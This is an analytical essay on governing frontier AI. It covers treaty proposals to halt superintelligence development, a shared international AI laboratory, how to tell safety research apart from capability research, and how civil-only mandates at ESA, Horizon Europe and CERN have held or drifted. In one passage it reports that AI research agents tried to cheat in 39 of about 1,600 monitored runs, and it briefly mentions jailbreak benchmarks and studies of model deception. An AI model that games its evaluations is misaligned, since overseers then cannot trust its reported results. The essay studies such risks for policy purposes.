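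In such cases, they propose that researchers could ask the division for a ruling, and that anyone who made a restricted discovery by accident would report it through a secure channel so that governments could contain it. American officials already make similar decisions about nuclear secrets. The procedure works only if people recognise what they have found before they tell their colleagues.

The halt is largely meant to give time for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. However, the list of possible exemptions for training runs includes safety evaluations but not alignment research. An alignment method that also made models much more capable could be illegal.

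A ban on teaching and publishing also seriously restricts scientific freedom, and Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea. They point to precedents such as the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information on certain nuclear subjects secret from the moment anyone produced it. American courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The Act also covered a narrow subject that few people outside government worked on, whereas universities around the world teach how to train AI models.

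Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse powers to track researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This argument will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon. For everyone else, the surveillance has a definite downside and only a speculative benefit.

Research that needs little compute is harder to restrict. If someone found a very different way to build AI that worked on ordinary computers, a few people could develop it in secret, and Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would not be robust to this. AI models might also do the restricted research themselves. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were probably not capable enough to contribute much, but that judgement is out of date, since AI now does a growing share of research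 at the leading companies. The agreement would leave existing models running, and checking what they are working on is much harder than detecting the training of a new model.

A global restriction must also deal with states that refuse to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both the United States and China without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Scher and colleagues would therefore deny advanced chips to non-members. This could work for a while, because TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. But China is developing its own chip industry, so its membership is essential.

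A state that left the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Because North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, the draft goes well beyond sanctions. Any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the facilities or, as a last resort, bomb them. The Council would review the attack only afterwards, and it probably couldn't condemn either of its two members unless both agreed. A false alarm about a data centre could therefore start a war, although Scher and colleagues argue that states would act in self-defence anyway and that written limits might restrain them.

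They also acknowledge that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign. They suggest starting with joint declarations, moving on to confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs, and only then limiting training and research.

### Belfield's combination of an agency and a laboratory

Governments could create both an international inspectorate and a shared laboratory. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) summarises an early proposal for this by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge. An international agency would monitor how countries used compute, and only countries that accepted its rules could accumulate large amounts of it. A "CERN for AI" would conduct frontier training runs in a single facility and share the resulting models under the agency's supervision.

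Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expanded this into four institutions. The first is national regulation of training runs above a high compute threshold (10²⁶ FLOP at the time). Developers would at first notify the government and assess the risks, and might eventually need permission both to train and to release a model. The second is an International AI Agency, which would harmonise these national rules and check that countries followed them. It would also promote research and share the benefits, giving states more reason to join than if it only sent inspectors.

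The third institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, would stop countries without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. Belfield argues that AI suits this kind of control better than nuclear technology does. Each type of dual-use nuclear equipment under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only 1 to 3.

The fourth is the laboratory, now a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin as a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, and gradually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Belfield thinks it could be safer and more legitimate than projects run by one company or one country. The rules would apply to everyone, and the laboratory would be a supervised place for work that others could no longer easily do.

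Belfield's limit is a hundred times higher than MIRI's, and he expects it to rise so that it covers only a few of the largest models. He does not propose banning research into better training methods. That spares scientists most of the surveillance in MIRI's draft, but it also means that dangerous models could come to need so little compute that regulators would not look at them. Belfield acknowledges that large improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for all four institutions.

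The joint project's other weakness is its order of events. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase, whereas Scher and colleagues would have China help run their treaty from the beginning. Under Belfield's plan, China would have to accept inspections or go without imported chips while an American-led laboratory pulled ahead. The Soviet Union rejected a similar sequence in 1946, and China can already make some of its own chips.

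## Whether safety research can be told apart from capability research

A safety-only laboratory needs a rule that separates safety research from capability research so that it can decide which projects to reject. A general ban such as MIRI's needs a similar rule to define the work it restricts.

Richard Ngo, in *Defining alignment research*, calls the distinction "fairly confused". He argues that alignment and capability are mainly properties of AI systems, and that people go wrong when they treat them as kinds of research. A model can be skilful and badly behaved, or clumsy and well behaved, but a single experiment may teach its developers how to change both. A mandate still has to sort projects, and it could use four tests:

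- Aim: a project passes if the researchers propose it in order to make AI safer.
- Effect: it passes if it does not noticeably raise what AI models can do in general.
- Means: it passes if it stays below a set amount of compute or size of model, or uses only certain types of model.
- Output: it passes if it produces something of a permitted form, such as a paper or a testing tool, and no new trained model.

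A council reviewing a proposal can check its aim, planned means and intended output. But people's real concern is the effect of the research, which becomes clear only later, sometimes years later.

### What researchers say they are doing

Presenting a gain in capability as progress in safety is called "safetywashing". *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways it happens. Other researchers may accept a paper as safety work because it comes from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher, a company may want to look responsible, or an applicant may want a grant from a funder of safety research. A laboratory that funded only safety research would give all its staff the same incentive as the grant applicant to present their work as safety.

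Honest researchers also disagree about what counts as safety research. Some define the field broadly, as any work that reduces harm from AI, but *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that the field often behaves as if the definition were narrower. Some researchers and organisations count only work on catastrophic risks from future systems, and others accept only methods that resemble safety engineering. One participant in a forum discussion, *Alignment and capabilities*, finds the distinction "not fuzzy at all", but only by reserving the word "alignment" for methods that keep working once AI is much more capable than people and their organisations. A council could not apply that definition to a proposal today because nobody has an AI that capable to test the method on.

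### Learning from human feedback

The most important dual-use result in AI safety so far was clearly safety research if judged by its aim. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method that the company's safety team developed with DeepMind's. Programmers usually tell a learning system what to do by writing a formula for its reward, but a slightly wrong formula can produce dangerous behaviour, so the teams had a person watch two short video clips of the system and choose the better one. The system worked out a reward function from these choices, trained on it, and then showed the person the clips for which its reward estimates were most uncertain. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour.

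OpenAI's alignment team later applied the idea to GPT-3, a language model that had been trained to predict the next word of internet text and often failed to do what users asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three steps. Contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a second model was trained to predict their rankings. Finally, the team trained the language model to produce answers that the second model would rank highly.

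The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The new models also invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 when the answer had to come from a given text. Most of the training prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and it is hard to separate the gain in safety from the improvement to the product. OpenAI used similar training for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

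This project might well have passed a test of measured effect. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training made the model worse on several standard language tests, a decline they called an "alignment tax", although they recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original training text. The model's general ability had hardly changed, but people could make much better use of it, which made it worth far more money.

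Researchers still disagree about how much reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) sped up AI. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2017 announcement of the method, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. In the discussion under the post, he argued that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that someone else would have developed RLHF anyway. A critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which other people guessed had been trained without RLHF. It behaved so badly that he thought it could not succeed commercially.

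Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic estimated closer to 8 to 16 weeks. Both had little evidence, and even the higher estimate is a modest effect for the most famous case of safety research that ended up in products. Christiano also conceded that the follow-up safety methods he had hoped for needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so researchers could have waited.

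A review panel in 2017 would have seen a simulated robot doing backflips. To refuse the project, the panel would have had to foresee that large language models would be developed and that their failure to follow instructions would be a main obstacle to selling them.

### Measuring the effect on general capability

Ren and colleagues wanted to replace arguments about intentions with numbers. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense puzzles. They rescaled the scores so that every test had the same average and spread, and put them in a table B with one row per model and one column per test. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then gave them the set of weights, PC₁, that best separates the models from one another. The capability score of model i is its weighted total:

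capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the table, so models that do well on one test of ability usually do well on the others.

They then ranked the same models on a safety benchmark and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The twelve ability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so Ren and colleagues treat a safety benchmark with a similar correlation as one more test of ability. They count anything below 0.4 as low. In the table below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

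| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising stronger AI | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.787 |
| GPQA | Very hard science questions; also meant for research on supervision | 0.777 |
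| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.285 |
| GCG | Resisting automated jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards) | −0.284 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability, so a developer could raise its score on any of them by training a larger model and then announce progress on safety. Some benchmarks had negative correlations, which means the problem gets worse as models improve. More capable models flattered their users more and knew more about biological weapons. Work on those problems is the least likely to be capability research presented as safety research.

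Whether calibration research counts as safety or capability research can depend on how calibration is measured. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy on a general knowledge test, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.201. The Brier score adds the term p(1 − p) to the squared calibration error, where p is the share of answers that are right. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 60 per cent of the time therefore scores 0.24, and one that is right 95 per cent of the time scores about 0.05. Lower is better, so the second model gets the better score only because it is more accurate. A mandate that permitted "research on calibration" without naming the measure would also permit work that improved only accuracy.

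Later studies support the general warning but make the individual numbers look less reliable. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated with capability, positively or negatively, more strongly than with scores on other tests of the same kind. Tests of refusal and excessive refusal did measure something separate from capability. The pattern held for models from before and after October 2024. But the way a benchmark was scored often affected the results more than its subject did. Benchmarks that used another AI model as the judge gave similar results whatever they were supposed to measure.

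In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues examined tests for AI agents. One test asks a model to read records of what agents did and say which were unsafe. The usual score on this test correlated at 0.76 with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that the model recognised as harmless correlated at only 0.16. The second correlation had been 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models, and it fell when they had tested twenty. They also found that a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the usual score. One of their two measures of capability was GPQA, which its creators had offered as a tool for safety experiments.

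A more basic problem with using these correlations to judge a project is that they compare many models that differ in size, age and training. They may partly reflect newer models having had more safety training, and they don't show what would happen if researchers applied one new method to one model. A council would learn more by requiring researchers to run that experiment and measure the model's safety and general ability before and after. Ren and colleagues doubt that such norms last, because researchers have dropped them when a benchmark became popular. A laboratory's council could enforce the norm more firmly than a scattered research community can, because it pays for the work.

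A before-and-after experiment would still miss effects on usefulness, as the history of human feedback suggests. It also cannot determine how much safety is worth. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that one could judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 simply because GPT-5 can help design weapons and GPT-2 can't. By that standard, nearly any gain in ability makes a model less safe, whatever the researchers were working on.

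### Compute and the form of the result

The council could avoid these arguments by limiting means, because it can count chips. But the ideas that make AI more capable often take little compute to find. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 training improvements used by the developers of two leading open models, and estimated how much compute the original experiments took. About half would have been possible with eight H100 chips. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took around 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1/250 of what MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

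Barnett counted only published experiments, so the total compute used, including on failed experiments, was higher. The compute used to develop new improvements has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year, which would make a limit on compute more effective in future. But a quarter of the improvements needed almost no compute to develop, because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and required only enough chips to test them.

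Compute is even weaker evidence of purpose, since both kinds of research run on the same chips. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and moves it among research, customers and other uses. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using compute thresholds as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. That seems right for a research mandate too. A very large training run deserves questions, but a project with only a small one may still be harmful.

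A rule that allows papers but forbids new trained models would be the easiest to check, because it depends only on the form of the output. It would stop the most visible leaks but still let out general methods that every developer can copy. The transformer, for example, was published as a paper, and it did far more for AI capability than the translation models its inventors trained to test it.

### Interpretability and automated research

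Recent projects suggest that interpretability, which looks like pure safety work, is becoming less so. Ren and colleagues could not test whether it was pure safety work because the field had no established benchmarks. Goodfire, a company that builds tools for looking inside models, wants to use interpretability to guide training while it happens. Its *Intentional design* describes current training as an "astronomically expensive lottery ticket", in which developers find out what they have got only afterwards. Goodfire says in a funding announcement, *Our Series B*, that it is starting to put more energy into guiding training this way. Developers who waste less training would get safer models, and also cheaper and better ones.

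In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues built interpretability into training from the start. Their model, Steerling-8B, can trace a piece of its output to parts of the prompt, to concepts that people understand and to training data. It is competitive with open models that took 2 to 16 times as much compute, but those models came from other developers, so other differences may explain part of the saving. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that built-in interpretability often makes training harder and more expensive. An interpretability project may therefore make capable models more or less expensive to train, and its title doesn't indicate which.

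Evaluations can also serve both purposes, as Bucknall and colleagues warned, and automated research makes the line harder still. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine AI agents to work on a well-known alignment problem: how people could train systems more capable than themselves. In place of people, a small, weak model supervised a larger one. The agents tried to maximise the share of the larger model's potential that training with the weak teacher recovered:

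recovered share = (result with weak teacher − weak model's own result) ÷ (result with correct answers − weak model's own result)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. The aim was safety, but the agents' score measured how well a model could judge chat answers, and the researchers then tried the methods on mathematics and code, all skills that companies want their models to have. In practice the work did little to advance capabilities, because one of the best methods made no measurable difference when the researchers tried it in Anthropic's production training. The agents may matter more than anything they found, since someone could give them any other problem that has a clear score. Capability research has more of these problems, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns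 that automation may therefore speed it up more than safety research.

*Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes a later experiment in which Anthropic had its models look for ways to reduce ten faults in other models, including deception and sycophancy. A monitoring agent read every proposed method before it was run, partly to enforce a rule against methods that reduced general ability. That rule makes sense for a company, because customers do not want a safer model that is less useful. A safety-only mandate would need the opposite rule, against methods that raise general ability too much. The experiment suggests that AI could screen large numbers of proposals cheaply. But Anthropic checked only a few abilities chosen in advance, and it caught the research agents trying to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 runs.

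### Five projects and four tests

Suppose a safety-only laboratory bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and its council receives five proposals. The first is a filter that stops jailbreaks. The second is an interpretability tool that also shows which training data is wasted, cutting the cost of training by a fifth. The third is a model that predicts the shapes of proteins for drug research, trained with 10²³ FLOP. The fourth is a general-purpose model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, which the researchers would use only to study how large models deceive people. The fifth is a group of AI agents that searches for better ways to supervise stronger models.

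| Project | Aim | Effect | Means | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak filter | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass: a tool |
| Interpretability tool | Pass | Fail: cheaper training for everyone | Pass | Pass: a tool |
| Protein model | Fail: medicine | Pass: no general ability | Pass | Fail: a trained model |
| Model for studying deception | Pass | Unclear: no new method, but a very capable model | Fail: far above the limit | Fail: a trained model |
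| AI research agents | Pass | Unclear: depends on what they find | Pass | Unclear: software that could work on other problems |

The council would approve only the jailbreak filter if it required a pass on every test, but it would approve all five if one pass were enough. How the council combines the tests therefore matters at least as much as the tests themselves.

The interpretability tool is the hardest case because it fails only one test, and nobody can apply that test with confidence in advance. Its developers may not discover the saving until they have built the tool. The model for studying deception looks much worse on paper, but it may help outside developers less than the tool would if the laboratory keeps the parameters private and publishes only what it learns about deception. Advocates of a frontier laboratory have cases like this in mind when they complain that a safety-only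 mandate would forbid the most useful experiments. Their opponents can reply that a laboratory with such a strong model would find it hard to use it for only one purpose.

The protein model shows a different weakness in the four tests, which separate safety research from capability research but do not identify dangerous projects. The model does nothing for general AI and would be welcome at a civil and open laboratory. But a model that helps design medicines may also help design toxins, and none of the tests covers that risk.

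### Working with an imperfect line

Supporters of a safety-only body can accept all this and still defend the mandate. CERN's Convention does not define "fundamental" either, and its Council has managed without a definition. The tests give the same result for some projects, and a council could build its rules around those projects.

A research mandate could start with a list of permitted subjects. Sycophancy, resistance to jailbreaks and the removal of knowledge useful for weapons are good candidates, because making models larger does not by itself solve these problems. There is also some evidence that working on such problems directly helps. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that training aimed at safe behaviour made agents much less vulnerable than general improvement alone would predict. The list should name the measure as well as the subject,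 as the calibration example shows. Its entries should also expire, since Ren and colleagues mention robustness tests that may once have measured something distinct but now mostly track general ability.

Projects not on the list would need individual review. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) offers a worksheet for this. Its questions include whether the work advances tasks that capability researchers already study, whether it helps with planning, efficiency or prediction, and whether it improves safety only as a by-product of improving something else. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on interpretability, includes a completed worksheet. The answers include a candid admission that the research might make people worry less about deceptive AI and so encourage developers to race harder. But another question on the form is how the project improves safety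 more than capability, which assumes that it does, so a council would want someone other than the applicant to fill it in.

The mandate could also ban a few things outright, such as training a general-purpose model above a compute limit, or running a project whose only measure of success is a test of general ability. These bans would rule out little research, but violations would be easy to identify.

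Whether such a system is good enough depends on how the effects of its mistakes are distributed. If the average misfiled project helps capability research only slightly, the laboratory can tolerate many of them, because companies do far more of that research. The history of human feedback suggests that a few projects may account for most of the effect, and that these can look like safety work to everyone involved. A council could reduce this danger by reviewing projects again before publication, when it can measure what the method does rather than guess. Refusing to publish also has drawbacks, particularly for a body that other countries trust because it is open.

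### A trial that could settle the dispute

Both sides are arguing from a handful of examples, and a fairly cheap trial would give them more evidence. A research funder could ask two independent panels, working from the same written rules, to sort several hundred new proposals into safety and capability research. It would fund the projects as usual, whatever the panels decided. After about three years, other researchers would estimate how much each result had helped general AI, measured as the extra compute a developer would have needed for the same gain. Barnett suggests estimating this for individual improvements. The researchers would also have to record commercial use, which a measure of compute alone would miss. Old proposals would be quicker to study, but the panels would recognise the famous ones.

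If the two panels mostly agreed, and the projects both called safety research turned out to have added little to capability, a safety-only mandate would be workable even without a clear definition. If the panels agreed no more often than chance would predict, what the mandate allowed would depend on who sat on the council. The hardest result to handle would be that the panels agreed with each other but were wrong about the few projects that mattered most. Better wording would not fix that, and a safety-only laboratory would have to control what it publishes as carefully as which projects it starts.

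## Whether a civil-only rule lasts

A civil and open AI laboratory would depend on a lasting ban on military work. CERN has had such a ban since 1953, but a proton collider has little military use. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the EU's research programme adopted similar rules in fields that matter far more to armies, and both now fund defence work. ESA reinterpreted its treaty to allow this, while the EU changed its law.

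### How "peaceful" came to include defence

ESA develops satellites and rockets and runs space missions for 23 member states. Article II of its 1975 Convention commits them to cooperate "for exclusively peaceful purposes". "Peaceful" could mean non-military, which would keep ESA out of defence altogether, or non-aggressive, which would let it do almost anything short of helping someone to attack or threaten another state.

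The agency now takes the second view. In a statement quoted in Parsonson's *What does “exclusively peaceful” really mean?*, ESA bases this reading on the UN Charter and the Outer Space Treaty. ESA also maintains that it and its members have "consistently" interpreted the clause this way.

That is hard to reconcile with an ESA article that SpaceNews carried in 2002. The writer remarked in passing that the Convention "rules out any military activity", and Antonio Rodotà, then ESA's Director General, promised that contributing to European security would not mean starting military programmes. But his strategy director, Jean-Pol Poncelet, a former Belgian defence minister, thought the clause "no longer has the meaning intended" by its Cold War founders. For ESA, he said, it had basically come to mean "non-aggressive". He firmly opposed amending the Convention because he thought what mattered was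 that everyone interpreted it the same way.

Europe's Ariane rocket had launched military satellites, and engineers had tested one of them, the intelligence satellite Helios, at ESA's technical centre in the Netherlands. No member state thought this broke the agency's principles, so Poncelet concluded that the consensus had moved.

This is how mandate drift happens. An institution's work changes gradually while its written mandate stays the same. Nobody objected when ESA tested another organisation's satellite, a step that did not make it a defence agency. Poncelet could then cite the lack of objections as proof that the members accepted a wider reading of the mandate.

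ESA's legal interpretation changed soon afterwards. *Space and security policy in Europe* (Silvestri 2003), which summarises an ESA-funded study by several research institutes, says the clause had traditionally made it hard for ESA to do openly security-related work. But it reports that ESA had recently re-examined the clause's legal meaning and concluded that the Convention did not stop it from running defence programmes. ESA had also introduced security clearances. One table in the study lists ESA as a source of technology for attacking hostile satellites, although no such programme followed.

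ESA therefore had its legal argument by 2003, but its members did not approve an openly defence-related programme until 2025. Neither the treaty nor the agency's basic reading of it changed in that time. Meanwhile, ESA helped the EU build the Galileo navigation system and the Copernicus Earth observation programme. Both had possible military uses, which, according to Gleason (2026), the programmes' documents played down.

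Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made European governments much more interested in military satellites. Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new ‘non-aggressive’ space security initiative* (2025) adds a second reason, these governments' growing doubt that they could rely on the United States for these services.

### What the Bremen council approved

ESA's procedures made the last step fairly easy. All members must contribute to a core programme that includes space science, but they can choose whether to join most other projects. According to ESA's *The European Space Agency as a mechanism and an actor* (2018), the Council first checks that a proposed optional programme fits the Convention, and a majority of all member states must accept it. The states that want the programme then agree on its contents and pay for it. A government with misgivings can stay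 out, so it has less reason to oppose the proposal. Austria, Ireland and Switzerland are militarily neutral members of ESA, and their membership did not prevent the change.

The Council took the first step in June 2025, when it passed an enabling resolution for a programme called European Resilience from Space. In *ESA Director General address, Brussels 28 October*, Aschbacher described a system that would combine surveillance, navigation and secure communications, and would photograph a given place at intervals of under 30 minutes. Countries would keep control of their own satellites and share spare capacity.

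Director General Josef Aschbacher insisted that this needed no new legal agreement. He told Posaner (*European Space Agency launches into defence with military satellite plan*, 2025) that member states had discussed the wording at length the year before, and that the best proof they accepted the new interpretation was that they had asked him to propose a programme. Poncelet made much the same argument in 2002, treating members' behaviour as evidence of what their treaty meant.

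Ministers meeting in Bremen on 26 and 27 November 2025 approved contributions of €22.3 billion over three years. ESA (2025) calculated that this was 31 per cent more than at the previous such meeting in 2022, or 17 per cent more after inflation. The ministers' resolution recognised that ESA had the "credentials and tools" to develop technology for security and defence. ESA called the mandate for "non-aggressive defence purposes" a "historic change", but it also claims to have been consistent. It can defend both claims only by saying that the decision to act was new, while the legal reading behind it was more than twenty years old.

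Accounts of the new programme's budget differ. Payload's *ESA Keeps the Door Open for More Defense Funding* reports that ESA asked for €1.35 billion and got €1.2 billion, a little over 5 per cent of its total. Breaking Defense reports that the full €1.35 billion was approved. The Estonian Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications' *European Space Ministers Open a New Era in Defence Innovation* (2025) gives €1.4 billion for defence-related programmes, which may include slightly more than this one. ESA kept subscriptions open for another year, hoping to raise at least €250 million more from defence ministries, which had not had time to move money from their own budgets.

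Some members, notably Poland, had pushed for this. Defence24's *ESA launches into European defence* (2025) reports that Poland raised its contribution to ESA from €194 million to €731 million. ESA also signed a letter of intent with Poland about a possible new centre there for security and dual-use work.

### The critics' answer and the first year

The legal objection is that the broad reading makes the clause redundant. Persoz (2023) raises this objection about space law in general rather than ESA. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter already forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. If "peaceful" means no more than that, a promise to be peaceful adds nothing to what every UN member has already promised. Persoz acknowledges that recent scholars mostly favour the "non-aggressive" reading because states have behaved in line with it.

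Sarah Madden, a space lawyer whom Parsonson interviewed, supports ESA for similar reasons. She points out that member states vote on the programmes, so they are evidently comfortable with the interpretation. That is a good legal argument and probably puts ESA on safe ground. But Persoz's point still matters to anyone who wants a clause that limits research. A satellite that photographs troops every half hour can warn of an attack or help to plan one, and its engineers do the same work in either case.

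Parsonson worries about how defence will affect the rest of ESA. At Bremen, members pledged €167 million for one Earth observation part of the new programme, which had a target of €100 million. Human and robotic exploration got just over €2.9 billion of the €3.7 billion that ESA had first planned. Space science is safer because every member has to pay for it. One round of funding can't prove that defence took money from exploration, but governments now have a reason to prefer projects with a military use. Parsonson also worries that adversaries will treat ESA's equipment as a target.

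The programme moved ahead in 2026. In January ESA named the head of a new directorate that would follow the "security and defence priorities" of its members and the EU. In March its Council let Canada join the Earth observation part (ESA, 2026). By June officials had agreed on what the future observation system should be able to do, according to Aviation Week's *European Earth Observation Requirements Sign-Off Could Spur Extra Cash*. In September ESA awarded the first contracts, hiring ICEYE and Leonardo to lead rival design studies for an EU observation service that will support security and defence from 2028 (ESA, 2026). The European Commission is paying for the studies.

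A civil-only rule may also come under pressure from a major funder. Gleason calculates that the EU will have put almost €9 billion into ESA's work between 2021 and 2027, making it the agency's largest contributor even though it is not a member. The EU has also made defence a main purpose of its own space policy, and Gleason expects that it could draw ESA further into defence work. A research body's direction may therefore change with its largest contributor's priorities, even if its members and treaty stay the same.

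### The EU's civil-only research rule

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, has a budget of about €95 billion. Article 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/695 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) requires research under the main programme to focus exclusively on civil applications. The previous programme, Horizon 2020, had the same rule. The European Commission's *Explanatory note on exclusive focus on civil applications* traces it to that programme's article on ethics.

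The EU pays for military research separately, through the European Defence Fund. *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) sets the fund's rules, and its budget for the same seven years is nearly €8 billion. Article 7 prohibits transfers between the two budgets. This should have protected the civil rule, since governments that wanted joint military research already had a fund for it.

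Screening starts when applicants declare on the standard form that their proposal has an exclusive focus on civil applications; *Is developing materials for defence purposes an eligible topic for MSCA* (2024) reproduces the wording. If the project involves dual-use items, they also confirm that they will comply with the laws on exporting them. Expert reviewers then consider whether the proposal fits the programme. Under the European Commission's *Guidance note — Research with an exclusive focus on civil applications* (2021), eligibility depends on the intended use, so research meant for military applications is ineligible.

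A project's eligibility depends on whether its purpose is civil, not on who applies or what technology it uses. *Dual use in Horizon Europe*, a set of slides for applicants, explains that arms companies and military organisations may take part if the research itself is civil. Dual-use technology may also qualify, such as augmented-reality glasses that help rescuers see invisible hazards. Soldiers could use the glasses too, but the project is eligible because its purpose is to rescue civilians.

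A civil-only rule relies heavily on applicants' stated intentions. It excludes a proposal for a missile and discourages universities from designing projects around an army's needs. It can't stop a company from using EU money to develop a navigation system for rescue drones and then selling it to an army. CERN's clause likewise can't stop later military use of the work it covers.

In January 2024 the Commission published a white paper on whether this separation still made sense. The Commission argued that civil and military technology increasingly overlap, and offered three options for the period after 2027. The EU could keep the existing rule and make it easier for results to pass between the civil and defence programmes. It could drop the exclusive civil focus in selected parts of the next research programme. Or it could create a separate fund for dual-use research. Many universities preferred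 the first option.

The EU then changed the rule before the current programme had ended. In April 2025 the Commission proposed a package to encourage defence investment, and by 19 December it was law as *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The regulation amended Horizon Europe and four other programmes.

The practical effect came in June 2026 through the European Innovation Council, the part of Horizon Europe that supports young technology companies. EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026) reports that companies developing dual-use technology, including AI, can now apply to the Council's main schemes for grants of up to €2.5 million and investments of up to €30 million. A separate €100 million call lets the EU buy shares directly in defence companies, including makers of drones and missile defences, which it had never done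 before.

The €100 million exception is small, at about a thousandth of Horizon Europe's budget, and most of the programme remains civil. But the EU took fourteen months to get from the proposal to the first call, compared with about three years for CERN's 1971 treaty amendment.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would replace the current regulation with a new one for 2028 to 2034. A majority therefore has to approve any civil-only rule again, or it will lapse. At CERN, by contrast, the rule stays in place unless every member state accepts an amendment changing it.

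Negotiations on the wider EU budget were still going on in 2026. The Commission has proposed €131 billion for defence and space, five times as much as in the current budget, according to Science|Business' *ESA members agree €22 billion three-year budget* (2025). Heads of government were due to discuss the budget in June, aiming for a final agreement later, according to a notice on the website that carries ENAAT's *Open Statement to Members of the European Parliament*. ENAAT, a network of groups that oppose the arms trade, joined other campaigners in asking them to reject the increase in military spending.

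### CERN's rule and its critics

CERN's members have never changed the military clause in its mandate. In response to the war in Ukraine, they ended the laboratory's cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024 but did not change the mandate.

Two physicists in Geneva, André Gsponer and Jean-Pierre Hurni, argued that the clause achieved less than it seemed to, because CERN's research served weapons work whether or not the laboratory intended it. Powerful accelerators can produce plutonium and tritium, which are used in nuclear weapons. In the 1980s the United States was also studying particle beams as a defence against missiles. Gsponer and Hurni were most concerned about antimatter, which releases a great deal of energy when it meets ordinary matter. In July 1986 an American-led team at CERN trapped antiprotons, the antimatter counterparts of protons, for the first time. The US Air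 Force was paying for studies of what antimatter might do at the time.

In a paper of 1987 they estimated how many antiprotons it would take to set off a thermonuclear explosion without an atomic bomb as the trigger:

number of antiprotons ≈ 10²¹ ÷ k²

Here k is the ratio of the compressed fusion fuel's density to its normal density. Fuel at a thousand times its normal density would need about 10¹⁵ antiprotons. CERN's present antiproton source delivers roughly 3 × 10⁷ every two minutes, so it would have to run for more than a century, with every particle stored, to supply that many. Nearly forty years later, nobody has built such a weapon.

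The antimatter bomb is therefore a poor argument against CERN. Gsponer and Hurni's better argument is that a laboratory can obey a civil-only rule perfectly and still train people, develop instruments and publish results that weapons designers want. CERN's record is good evidence that a laboratory can follow such a rule, but not that the rule keeps research away from armies.

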